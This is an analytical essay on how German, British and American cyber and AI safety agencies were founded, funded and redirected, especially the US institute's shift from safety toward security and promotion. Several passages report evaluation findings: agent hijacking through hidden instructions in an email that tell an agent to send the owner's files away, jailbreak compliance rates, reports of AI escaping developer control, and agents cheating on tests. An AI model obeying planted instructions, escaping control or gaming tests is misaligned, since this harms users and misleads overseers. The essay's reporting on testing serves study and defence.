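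Germany separated information security from intelligence gathering as the Cold War ended. Its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) began work in January 1991. It grew out of an office that had handled codes for the foreign intelligence service, but Parliament placed it under the Interior Ministry as a civilian body. BSI staff who find a flaw can report it without depriving their own agency of a source of intelligence.

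But the Interior Ministry also supervises the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, both of which want access to suspects' devices. Like Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima, the BSI answers to a ministry with conflicting interests. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published documents indicating that BSI staff had helped the police develop spyware. German critics have long called for the BSI to be more independent of the ministry.

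The German arrangement makes it easier for companies to trust the defenders, while the British one gives the defenders more knowledge. Comparing the two countries doesn't reliably show which arrangement protects people better, because neither government publishes how many flaws it keeps secret and Britain spends much more on electronic espionage. Governments can keep a protective mission going under either arrangement.

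### CISA's growth and losses

CISA has no espionage mission, so it has little reason to keep a software flaw secret. President Trump signed the law creating it on November 16, 2018, two years after Russian interference in a presidential election raised concern about foreign hackers. The law turned a Homeland Security directorate into an agency with its own director. CISA defends civilian federal networks and can order civilian agencies to repair flaws. It also advises the owners of power grids, hospitals, water systems and election equipment, but has little power to compel them.

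Its budget rose quickly under presidents of both parties. Congress provided about $1.7 billion for fiscal 2019, $2.0 billion a year for 2020 and 2021, $2.6 billion for 2022, and $2.9 billion a year for 2023 and 2024. After inflation, the budget grew about 40 percent in five years. Funding stayed near $2.9 billion in 2025, while the staff shrank.

Nearly 1,000 people, about a third of CISA's workforce, had left or stopped active work by mid-2025. Some lost their jobs and others resigned, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they included senior career officials. In January 2026 House Democrats questioned the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, about the losses (Government Executive, *Democrats press CISA’s acting chief over major staffing cuts*, 2026). By March Nick Andersen had replaced him as acting director, and Andersen announced plans to hire more than 300 people.

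The administration's budget for fiscal 2027 seems to contradict this plan. Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* reports that it would cut more than $700 million from CISA and abolish roughly 870 positions. But the budget counts vacant positions too, so many of the posts it removes could already be empty. That would fit the target of 2,800 employees that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave Congress in June, which is probably more than CISA had left after the departures.

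The proposal would still abolish some of the positions that deal with election security and with helping outside organizations, making those losses permanent. House appropriators advanced a bill with about $400 million more than the administration requested, including $31 million for critical hires, Circuit Magazine reported. The full House had not yet voted on it, and the Senate had not released its own version.

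### Why the administration cut CISA

The administration mainly argues that CISA had already drifted from its mission. In its 2026 budget proposal, the White House accused the agency of censoring Americans and neglecting critical systems, and promised to return it to defending federal networks and infrastructure. The censorship accusation refers mainly to the 2020 election, when CISA passed reports of suspected false information about voting to social media companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over federal contacts with those companies because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether officials had acted unlawfully.

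There was a reasonable case for ending that work, since an agency can protect voting machines without concerning itself with what people post about them. But the work was a small part of what CISA did, and ending it would have required removing far fewer than a third of the staff. Trump also had a personal grievance. He dismissed CISA's first director, Christopher Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs publicly defended the security of the election Trump had lost, and he ordered an investigation of Krebs in April 2025.

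CISA's losses fit starvation better than drift toward promotion. It kept its main legal duties and was given no promotional task, but it lost its permanent leadership and much of its staff. The end of its work on false information and the proposed cuts to election security are closer to a narrowing of its mission.

The change of government fits the timing of these losses much better than rivalry does, especially as FEMA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission came under pressure in the same months. Rivalry is a poor explanation because American officials had revealed in 2023 and 2024 that Chinese hackers were inside the networks of American power, water and communications companies, and such a threat would normally bring a cyber agency more money. The White House was also still interested in the subject, since Trump issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026.

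The cuts may also leave civilian protection more dependent on the NSA. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best AI models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. That kind of dependence, which Congress tried to prevent in 1987, contributed to the Dual_EC_DRBG failure.

In June 2026, Mullin said that rebuilding CISA would take about a year, or longer, after the Senate confirmed a new director. On August 20, five House Democrats asked GAO to review the effects of the cuts, writing that little is known about how they have affected CISA's services (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026). They asked how the workforce had changed over five years, which activities had changed as a result, what data CISA used to plan its hiring, and whether its staffing plans matched its mission. The answer about activities would matter most for judging whether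 CISA has kept to its mission, because a staff count cannot show whether the agency has stopped inspecting water systems or only closed a little-used office.

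## The founding of the AI safety institutes, 2023 and 2024

When the American and British governments announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, they said little about foreign rivals and wrote mostly about the harm AI might cause or help someone cause. A year later, the US institute set up a group to test AI models for threats to national security, and CISA and the NSA joined it.

### A taskforce for strategic advantage

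The UK institute began as a project to make Britain stronger in AI. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the UK government updated its security and foreign policy strategy. The government announced an AI taskforce in the strategy's chapter on generating "strategic advantage". That chapter listed China's growing technological power among the reasons Britain's strengths were becoming harder to maintain. The taskforce's job was to advance the country's "sovereign capability" in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

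In April the taskforce received £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* said that the money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement, and that the taskforce would make Britain globally competitive. The announcement mostly promoted capability, but it also promised work on safety and reliability, partly so that businesses would trust the systems enough to use them.

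The priorities changed within months. In June ministers appointed a chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned that spring about companies racing to build superhuman AI. Safety research became a key focus, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risks, according to the minister's statement in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). In November it became the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's work on public-sector uses of AI and on building up British capabilities stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

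The British body shifted from promoting AI toward protecting people from its risks while the rivalry with China continued. Warnings from prominent AI researchers in spring 2023, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's decision to host a summit on AI safety, explain the timing better than the rivalry does. The separation of promotion from protection resembles the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission, except that both British halves stayed in the same department.

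### The dangers the founders named

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, and China took part. In the declaration they signed there, the governments warned of intentional misuse and of "unintended issues of control" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). They expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

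*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, opens by calling ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The comparison is odd, because Sputnik alarmed Americans in 1957 by showing that a rival was ahead, while the paper describes surprise at a technology "of our own creation". The institute's mission was to minimize such surprises. It planned to test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or acquire weapons, whether they harmed society through bias or manipulation, how easily users could defeat their safeguards, and whether they might escape human control. The paper defines AI safety to include both deliberate and accidental harm. It mentions malicious actors but names no rival state.

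President Biden's order of October 30, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), covered a similar range of concerns, including fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and national security. Its definition of a dual-use model gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Biden wanted the United States to lead in AI, but he also told officials to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". Two days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced the US institute, again without naming a rival.

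On this evidence, only the early British taskforce was clearly founded under geopolitical threat. But the texts may understate the rivalry, since both governments published them around a summit that China was attending. Two weeks before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China. Rivalry still played a much smaller part in creating these institutes than it had in creating export controls in 1949.

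### Duties, money and legal basis

Neither the American nor the British institute had its own statute. Biden's executive order gave duties to the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, and the Commerce Department created the American institute to help carry them out. British ministers created theirs by announcement. A new president or minister could therefore easily change either institute's purpose.

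| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Host | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | DSIT |
| Legal basis | Executive order and departmental decision | Ministerial decision |
| First funding | $10 million | £100 million for the taskforce, then a yearly sum |
| Reporting line | NIST's director, then the commerce secretary | Technology secretary (the taskforce's chair also reported to the prime minister) |
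| Original duties | Help develop standards for safety, security and testing; develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content; provide test environments | Test advanced models; carry out safety research; share information |
| Power to block a model | None | None |

The £100 million that Araujo and colleagues list for the British institute "until 2030" was only the taskforce's start-up money. In the institute's founding paper, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed it. Later budgets are better compared with that yearly sum than with the £100 million. Even so, the British institute was far better funded than the American one, which had about a dozen staff in 2024.

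Both institutes belonged to organizations whose main purpose was to promote technology and industry. Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), a set of NIST slides, gives the agency's mission as promoting American "innovation and industrial competitiveness". DSIT's core function was to put Britain at the forefront of technological progress. In February 2024, Japan founded a similar institute in an agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which had supervised the country's nuclear regulator before Fukushima. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since left DSIT, and its government page lists it as part of the Cabinet Office.

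The institutes also justified safety partly as a way to spread AI. In the same NIST slides, Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, argued that safety creates trust, trust encourages adoption, and adoption speeds up innovation. The British paper likewise predicted that safer systems would "pave the way for increased adoption". Nobody ordered the institutes to increase the use of AI, so they did not have a dual mandate. But this justification gave their supporters a reason to lose interest if people adopted AI quickly without waiting for the tests.

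### Inspectors by invitation

Araujo and colleagues treat the American, British and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with a common design. All three were small government bodies, built around technical staff and devoted to the safety of advanced models. Testing models was central to their plans. They also did research, helped to develop standards, and brought together companies, academics and other governments. None could issue binding rules. The European Union's AI Office, founded in the same period, did similar technical work but also enforced a law.

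Araujo and colleagues see advantages in the institutes' lack of power. The institutes avoided political fights and the slow procedures that regulators need to be fair. They could hire well-known researchers, such as Paul Christiano in the United States and Geoffrey Irving in Britain. Critics they cite worried that voluntary cooperation would bring officials too close to the companies and weaken demand for real regulation. Others thought that testing a model on its own would miss harms that depend on where people use it.

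The institutes' greatest practical weakness was that they could test a model only if its developer agreed. By June 2023, leading companies had promised the British taskforce early or priority access to their models. In April 2024, Politico reported that some were not cooperating with the British institute's attempts to test models before release, which the institute denied. The US institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Neither institute could block a release, and the British paper stated that the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a release.

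The AI safety institutes cannot reject anything the way a nuclear regulator can reject a reactor, so they can show their independence only through what they test and publish. By October 2024, only the British institute had published significant results from its tests.

### The turn toward adversaries

The US institute prioritized national security before the 2024 election. In June, Kelly's presentation listed threats to national security as the first focus of the institute's testing, alongside broader plans for research and guidance. On October 24, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, whose title began with advancing American leadership. The memorandum made the institute the government's main contact for companies willing to have their models tested and assigned classified testing for nuclear and cyber dangers to the Energy Department and the NSA.

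In November the institute created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to help carry out the memorandum. The institute chaired the group, whose first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests together and assess risks in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure.

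Their list also included "conventional military capabilities", which is harder to classify because testing whether a model can help plan a battle may warn officials about an enemy's use of it, but may also show them what their own forces could do with it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* described the group as helping to maintain American leadership and to stop "adversaries from misusing American innovation". A year earlier, Biden had wanted to work with competitors to promote safety.

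A change of government cannot explain this shift, because the same administration wrote both texts. Rivalry is a better explanation, although a new institute with few staff might have started with weapons anyway, since they pose the gravest dangers. The institute also shifted its emphasis toward security without narrowing to it entirely, and kept its work on synthetic content and general guidance for developers.

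### A network of allies

International cooperation became more selective too. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to build a network of safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November, and China was not a member. The American standards body ANSI reported in *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) that the network had secured more than $11 million for research. The legal information service DataGuidance reported that members had agreed on principles for assessing risks and that the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a first joint test, of models working in several languages.

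The members still had reasons to keep secrets from one another. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that the two leading institutes freely share testing standards and definitions of AI incidents. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, because a method for drawing out a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it. Test results from unreleased models should generally stay out of the network, since a leak could help commercial or foreign competitors and make companies less willing to cooperate. Because safety research often makes a system more reliable and so more useful, as Thurnherr points out, rivalry limits cooperation even on research that everyone considers protective.

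### The safety co-option argument

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the language of an AI arms race does more damage than this, because it changes how much danger people will accept. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later helped found the formal study of risk.

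Starr separated the job of experts, who estimate how likely a technology is to cause harm, from that of society, which decides through its political institutions how much harm it will tolerate. That decision sets a threshold, a level of risk above which someone must act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people and a design target of one for every 100 million. In a city of a million, the limit would allow 100 deaths a year and the target would allow one a century.

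No government has set such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have set their own standards instead, and that fear of China makes those standards looser. Suppose a government would accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that a military AI system causes a serious accident, and testers estimate the chance at 1 in 100. The system fails under a fixed threshold. But if officials instead compare that risk with a guessed 1 in 20 chance of falling behind China by waiting, the same system passes.

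Khlaaf and Myers West's other main charge is that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering and changed its meaning. A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The acceptable level of risk is set beforehand. Some AI companies have used the term for arguments that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining such a catastrophe or giving its probability. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to general tests of a model's abilities, an approach they attribute to the UK institute and the Pentagon. They see no reason to approve AI for choosing military targets based on how it does on general puzzles, when aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. They expect the result to be unreliable weapons that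 an enemy can exploit, which would weaken the national security that officials wanted to protect.

Khlaaf and Myers West identify a real gap in the founding texts. Britain stated that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and neither government defined an unacceptable level of risk. But their argument is mainly about companies and armed forces. The institutes had no thresholds to weaken, and Khlaaf and Myers West do not show that any institute accepted a danger it would have rejected without the rivalry. They also dismiss many of the abilities the institutes test for as speculative, which was easier to defend before AI systems found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026.

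The paper's history is also too kind to the Cold War. The Atomic Energy Commission approved the Lake Erie reactor despite its advisers' doubts. This supports the paper's claim that rivalry can loosen standards, but it shows that this could happen to nuclear officials too.

### What the security framing brought

The best argument for presenting AI safety as national security is that it brought in expertise the institutes could not have hired. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires people who already know the secret details. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee that only governments could run such tests, because private testers would lack the knowledge and might face legal trouble. The director of GCHQ joined the British taskforce's advisory board in 2023, and ten American national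 laboratories joined TRAINS. But this help did not depend on rivalry with China, because weapons knowledge would be just as secret if the only concern were terrorists.

The framing explains less about the institutes' access to models. Companies made their promises to the British taskforce and signed their agreements with the US institute before the memorandum of October 2024. Araujo and colleagues suggest another reason for companies to cooperate: governments could impose stricter rules on those that refused.

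Political support is harder to assess. American critics were already arguing that a focus on safety would hold the country back against China. An institute that looks for weapons risks can answer that it is helping the country win, but one that studies biased medical advice cannot easily say the same. Support gained this way gives officials a reason to protect the weapons work and let the work on bias shrink, even if the institute's formal duties still cover both.

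## The US AI institute, 2025 and 2026

The institute's work on bias was among the first to be cut. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which removed much of the institute's formal purpose. Elizabeth Kelly left as director in early February. In March NIST sent the institute's research partners a revised agreement. WIRED reported that it no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or fairness among the skills partners should have, and that it made reducing "ideological bias" a priority for them. For three more months, the institute kept its name and its agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

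### New duties in June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's second name on June 3, 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but the duties he gave the institute mostly concern national security. NIST still publishes the list of duties, with "SI" in place of "AI". The table compares that list with what the Biden administration had wanted from the institute and from AI policy generally.

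| Subject | 2023 and 2024 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Safety, security and testing | Security, plus help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Dangerous abilities | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, evading human control | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical threats |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No duty |
| Fraud, discrimination and lost jobs | Among the concerns of Biden's order | No duty |
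| Foreign AI systems | No specific duty | Assess their abilities, spread, back doors and "malign foreign influence" |
| International competition | A theme from October 2024 | Assess its state |
| Other governments | Promote safety principles, including with competitors | Resist "burdensome" foreign rules and seek American dominance of standards |
| AI companies | Main government contact for testing, from October 2024 | Main government contact for testing and joint research |

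Most of the surviving duties concern attackers or weapons, so the list fits security narrowing. The last duties on the list, which concern foreign rules and standards, count as promotion. Assessing foreign systems can serve either security or promotion.

The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks. In June 2025 many officials would have called it speculative to worry about an AI system escaping its developer's control. By the autumn of 2026, according to ABC News, there had been alarming reports of this happening. The institute could now study such failures without a change to its duties, although every example in the list involves hostile use.

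Other parts of NIST still work on some of the missing subjects. Its Information Technology Laboratory tests tools for detecting faked images and studies how AI systems affect the people who use them. But the narrowing also affected the parent agency. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general guide to managing AI risks.

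### Flaws in an American product

The Action Plan contained more than 90 recommendations, and over 25 of them named NIST. These included testing for national security risks and helping other agencies evaluate AI systems. The plan also called for research on whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions. IFP, a Washington think tank, grouped the institute's new tasks into four large programs to estimate their cost.

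One early result was clearly protective. In the summer of 2025 the institute examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Its staff found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with an attack called agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material the system will read, such as an email telling it to send its owner's files to a stranger. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have given an intruder control of the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and both organizations described the work publicly that September.

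The institute had studied hijacking before its first renaming. In January 2025 it reported that the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 percent of attempts against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New attacks, designed with help from the UK institute, succeeded in 81 percent, which shows that a model can look safe only because it was tested against weak attacks.

The staff later automated this search. According to slides that NIST (2026) presented to its outside advisers in March, their system generates attacks, keeps the most successful ones and varies them. It measures how much effort an attacker needs to break each model. That is a better measure than the failure rate on a fixed set of attacks, because a developer can train a model to resist those attacks. In the slides, NIST also promotes the system as a way to show how much more vulnerable Chinese models are.

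### DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

At the end of September 2025, the institute published its first big report under its new name, which used 19 sets of tests to compare three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. A small OpenAI model matched DeepSeek's performance and cost 35 percent less on average.

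In the security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow hijackers' instructions. When evaluators used a common trick to get around safeguards, that model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party claims as the American models.

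A company in any country would want to know the hijacking results when choosing a model. It would have less use for a national ranking, but Lutnick emphasized the ranking, presenting the report as proof that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Even sound tests could serve as advertising, because officials chose which models to examine and how to announce the results.

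Later in 2025 the institute evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It judged the model the most capable from China at the time of release, but less capable than the leading American models. The model's answers were heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English. In April 2026 the institute tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and that summer it turned to Z.ai.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, reached conclusions that were less comfortable for American companies. When GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, it was probably the most capable open-weight model, or model that anyone could download and run. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

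The institute makes such comparisons on a scale where every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points higher should solve it about 76 percent of the time, and one 400 points higher about 91 percent. The institute can then plot the best American and Chinese models as separate lines and track the gap between them.

NIST (2026) also reported that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and attempts to bypass its safeguards better than other open-weight Chinese models. An office that only wanted to make Chinese products look bad would have had little reason to publish this result. More importantly for safety, the evaluators warned that anyone running such a model on their own computers can disable its safeguards.

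### Counting the reports

Counting these publications by subject shows how the institute's public work changed.

| Published work | Up to May 2025 | June 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on Chinese models | 0 | 5 |
| Joint exercises with the UK institute | 2, both on American models before release | 1 |
| Accounts of security flaws in American products | 1 | 1 |
| Main subjects of the reports | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Performance against American models, security, censorship and adoption |

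The two early joint tests covered an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. The five reports on Chinese models covered DeepSeek twice, Kimi once, and GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, once each. American models appear in those reports mainly for comparison.

Differences in access and confidentiality explain part of the imbalance. The institute can download an open-weight Chinese model and publish whatever it finds. It tests unreleased American models only with the developers' permission, and its agreements provide for sharing results in confidence so that companies can improve their safeguards. It would therefore publish more about Chinese models even if it spent most of its time on American ones. But the institute had already signed its first agreements before the two joint tests of 2024, and it still published those results, so confidentiality can't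 fully explain why similar reports did not follow.

The count also leaves out work on methods, which continued throughout. In early 2026 the institute asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on making test results valid and repeatable. Its staff also published research on AI agents that cheat on tests to get higher scores. This research is safety work in the older sense, because the failure involves no attacker and a developer who trusts an inflated score may release a system that is less reliable than it seems.

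### Adoption moves to the top of the list

By March 2026 the institute had five focus areas, according to the slides NIST showed its advisers:

- Support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy.
- Shape international conditions to favor the adoption of American AI.
- Track strategic competition with China.
- Support the secure deployment of American AI.
- Protect American AI from adversaries.

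The first two tasks are promotion. The third is closer to intelligence work, and the last two protect AI systems more directly than they protect the public. In 2024, Kelly had cited adoption as a reason for testing, arguing that safety would encourage it. Adoption was now a separate task, listed first.

Some staff time then went to speeding up the use of AI. NIST and the White House science office held online discussions about what was slowing its use in health care, education and finance. They wanted a plan for evaluations by the institute that would "lower barriers". Showing a hospital which system makes the fewest mistakes would both protect patients and increase sales. But if an evaluation found that the hospital should wait, that finding would count as a failure for a program meant to remove barriers.

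The institute's international work also took on a national tone. The network of institutes that was founded in San Francisco had removed "safety" from its name by February 2026, when the US institute helped publish the network's advice on testing. NIST (2026) announced that the institute would keep advocating for both American interests and sound measurement in the network.

Security testing also continued. The institute kept leading the TRAINS Taskforce, which Biden's officials had set up in November 2024, after the change of government. The taskforce passes its findings to national security agencies for their own use, so some of the institute's most important work may never become public.

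The institute was also gaining access to more companies. In March it had agreements with three leading developers that let its staff test models before and after release. The companies waived their terms of service so that testers could attack the models freely. On May 5 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. The permission to break safeguards suggests that the institute had not turned wholly to promotion, which would hardly require it. However, the companies could still withdraw at any time.

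### The order of June 2026

A month later the White House gave the most sensitive part of this work to others. Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in late May and had invited technology executives to the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it overnight. Trump called off the signing, saying he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of America's lead over China.

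Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The draft would have let developers give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and the final text cut this to 30. He cited rivalry with China as his reason for hesitating, but the rivalry had been just as intense when his staff wrote the draft, so the lobbying better explains what changed.

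The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a secret process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer those models for early testing and help officials choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get them first. The order rules out requiring a license or approval before a model is released.

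The order gives the institute no task by name. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, as they design the system, but the NSA does not have to consult NIST when it decides whether a particular model is covered. In October 2024, by contrast, Biden made the institute the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The new arrangement resembles Reagan's 1984 directive, which gave the NSA authority over computer security and reduced NIST's role, although this time NIST keeps its other work.

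There was a practical case for choosing the NSA, which has far more money, staff and classified knowledge of cyberattacks than the institute. A model that can break into a well-defended network needs expert testers. But the NSA is interested in attacks, and has no particular reason to check whether a model gives bad medical advice or deletes a company's records by mistake. If companies have limited time for government testers, the cyber tests are likely to come first.

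Critics disagreed about whether the order did too much or too little. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, doubted that companies would feel free to refuse and expected officials to use the arrangement to gain control over other aspects of AI. Both could be right, since a company may cooperate to stay on good terms with the government without having to fix anything the testers find.

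### Ten million dollars

The institute's budget barely changed while its duties grew. It started with $10 million, and Congress provided "up to" the same amount for fiscal 2026. At 3 percent annual inflation, that sum would have lost about 6 percent of its value over two years. Over the same period, the number of major American developers with testing agreements rose from two to at least five. Divided evenly, the budget would have fallen from $5 million to at most $2 million per developer, and it also had to cover reports on Chinese models, guidelines and advice to other agencies. Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute.

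In June 2026 Congress began to consider making the institute more secure by establishing it in law. On June 25 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to do this, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called this amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on the number of top technical experts the institute could hire.

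The two figures differ by $480 million over six years, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill's legal protection may matter more than the money, because until now a commerce secretary has been able to rewrite the institute's duties with a press release.

The bill would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Both parties on the committee were apparently content to leave "safety" out of the name. Obernolte was also working on a broader proposal that would establish the institute permanently in law while overriding many state AI laws. States would then lose some of their power to impose requirements on the companies the institute tests, and the institute cannot fill that gap because it has no such power.

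OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. Companies rarely lobby to strengthen a body that inspects them, but this is less unusual when the body can't withhold approval. Federal tests may reassure OpenAI's customers, and they give the company an alternative to dozens of state rules.

### Four directors and a silence

No one has led the institute for long since Kelly. ABC News reports that in April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him and resigned in July after three months. Officials described Fall's appointment as temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks, but Raman was still doing both jobs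 in November.

Fall's resignation became public on July 20, three days after NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment. By August, members of Congress were asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In November, ABC News still described the institute's research as unpublished.

That description is too broad. Besides the GLM-5.2 assessment, NIST lists a report on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14, and a guide to handling incidents during AI training and testing. On November 24 NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide open for comment until February 22, 2027. "Uplift" is the extra ability that people gain from using a model. Testers might give the same laboratory task to two groups of volunteers, only one of which can use the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. Uplift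 is a central question for biological weapons, because a model that only repeats what is in textbooks adds little danger.

The institute has not published a report, on its own, about the dangers of a particular American model. Members of Congress had good reason to ask about this, since the institute was signing agreements with more American developers than ever. ABC News reports departures from the institute, so a staff shortage may explain the lack of a report, but secrecy or pressure from senior officials could too.

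The rules that should protect the institute's findings have also changed. In May 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies, including the Commerce Department and therefore NIST, to return to the scientific integrity policies they had in January 2021 and to put a senior political appointee in charge of alleged violations. An official who altered a test result for political reasons might still break the rules, but an appointee of the same administration would handle the complaint.

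### A third name

Trump first suggested the term "super intelligence" in a speech at the United Nations in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on his social network, where about 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". A week after the speech, he signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc notes that the poll was the only consultation the order cited. The order required federal agencies to use the new term in letters, reports and websites, and gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress.

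Agencies with no connection to AI safety changed their vocabulary too. NIST had retitled its general AI page by the next day. NASA updated its 2024 introduction to AI, which is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen 2024). The institute would therefore have needed a new name even if nobody had wanted to change its work.

The order explains only part of the name. Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced a Center for SI Standards and Innovation, but someone also added "Advancing" and put innovation ahead of standards. These changes are slight evidence of a preference for promotion, because the institute's six duties did not change with the name.

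The wider campaign openly aimed to win. The White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a "race" and predicts that whoever builds the largest system of SI products and users will set global standards. It presents the June order as part of a series that began in January 2025 with the removal of barriers.

On the day of the September order, Trump signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats the accord as separate from the order. ABC News reports that Trump asked leading AI companies that month for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and that the administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. The institute would be an obvious choice to check compliance, because it already has testing agreements with several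 of these companies. Nobody had publicly given it the job by November, which suggests that its standing is low.

### Closer to the White House

In a November story carried by ABC News, two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute still formally reports to the commerce secretary through NIST's director. An informal reporting line is harder for outsiders to judge, because there may be no document showing who approved or delayed a report.

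Under the June order, the NSA must consult the president's science adviser and the national cyber director before it decides that a model is covered, but it need not consult NIST. Although the order leaves the institute out of these decisions, the institute's experts could still influence them if they work closely with either office, which strengthens the case for the arrangement.

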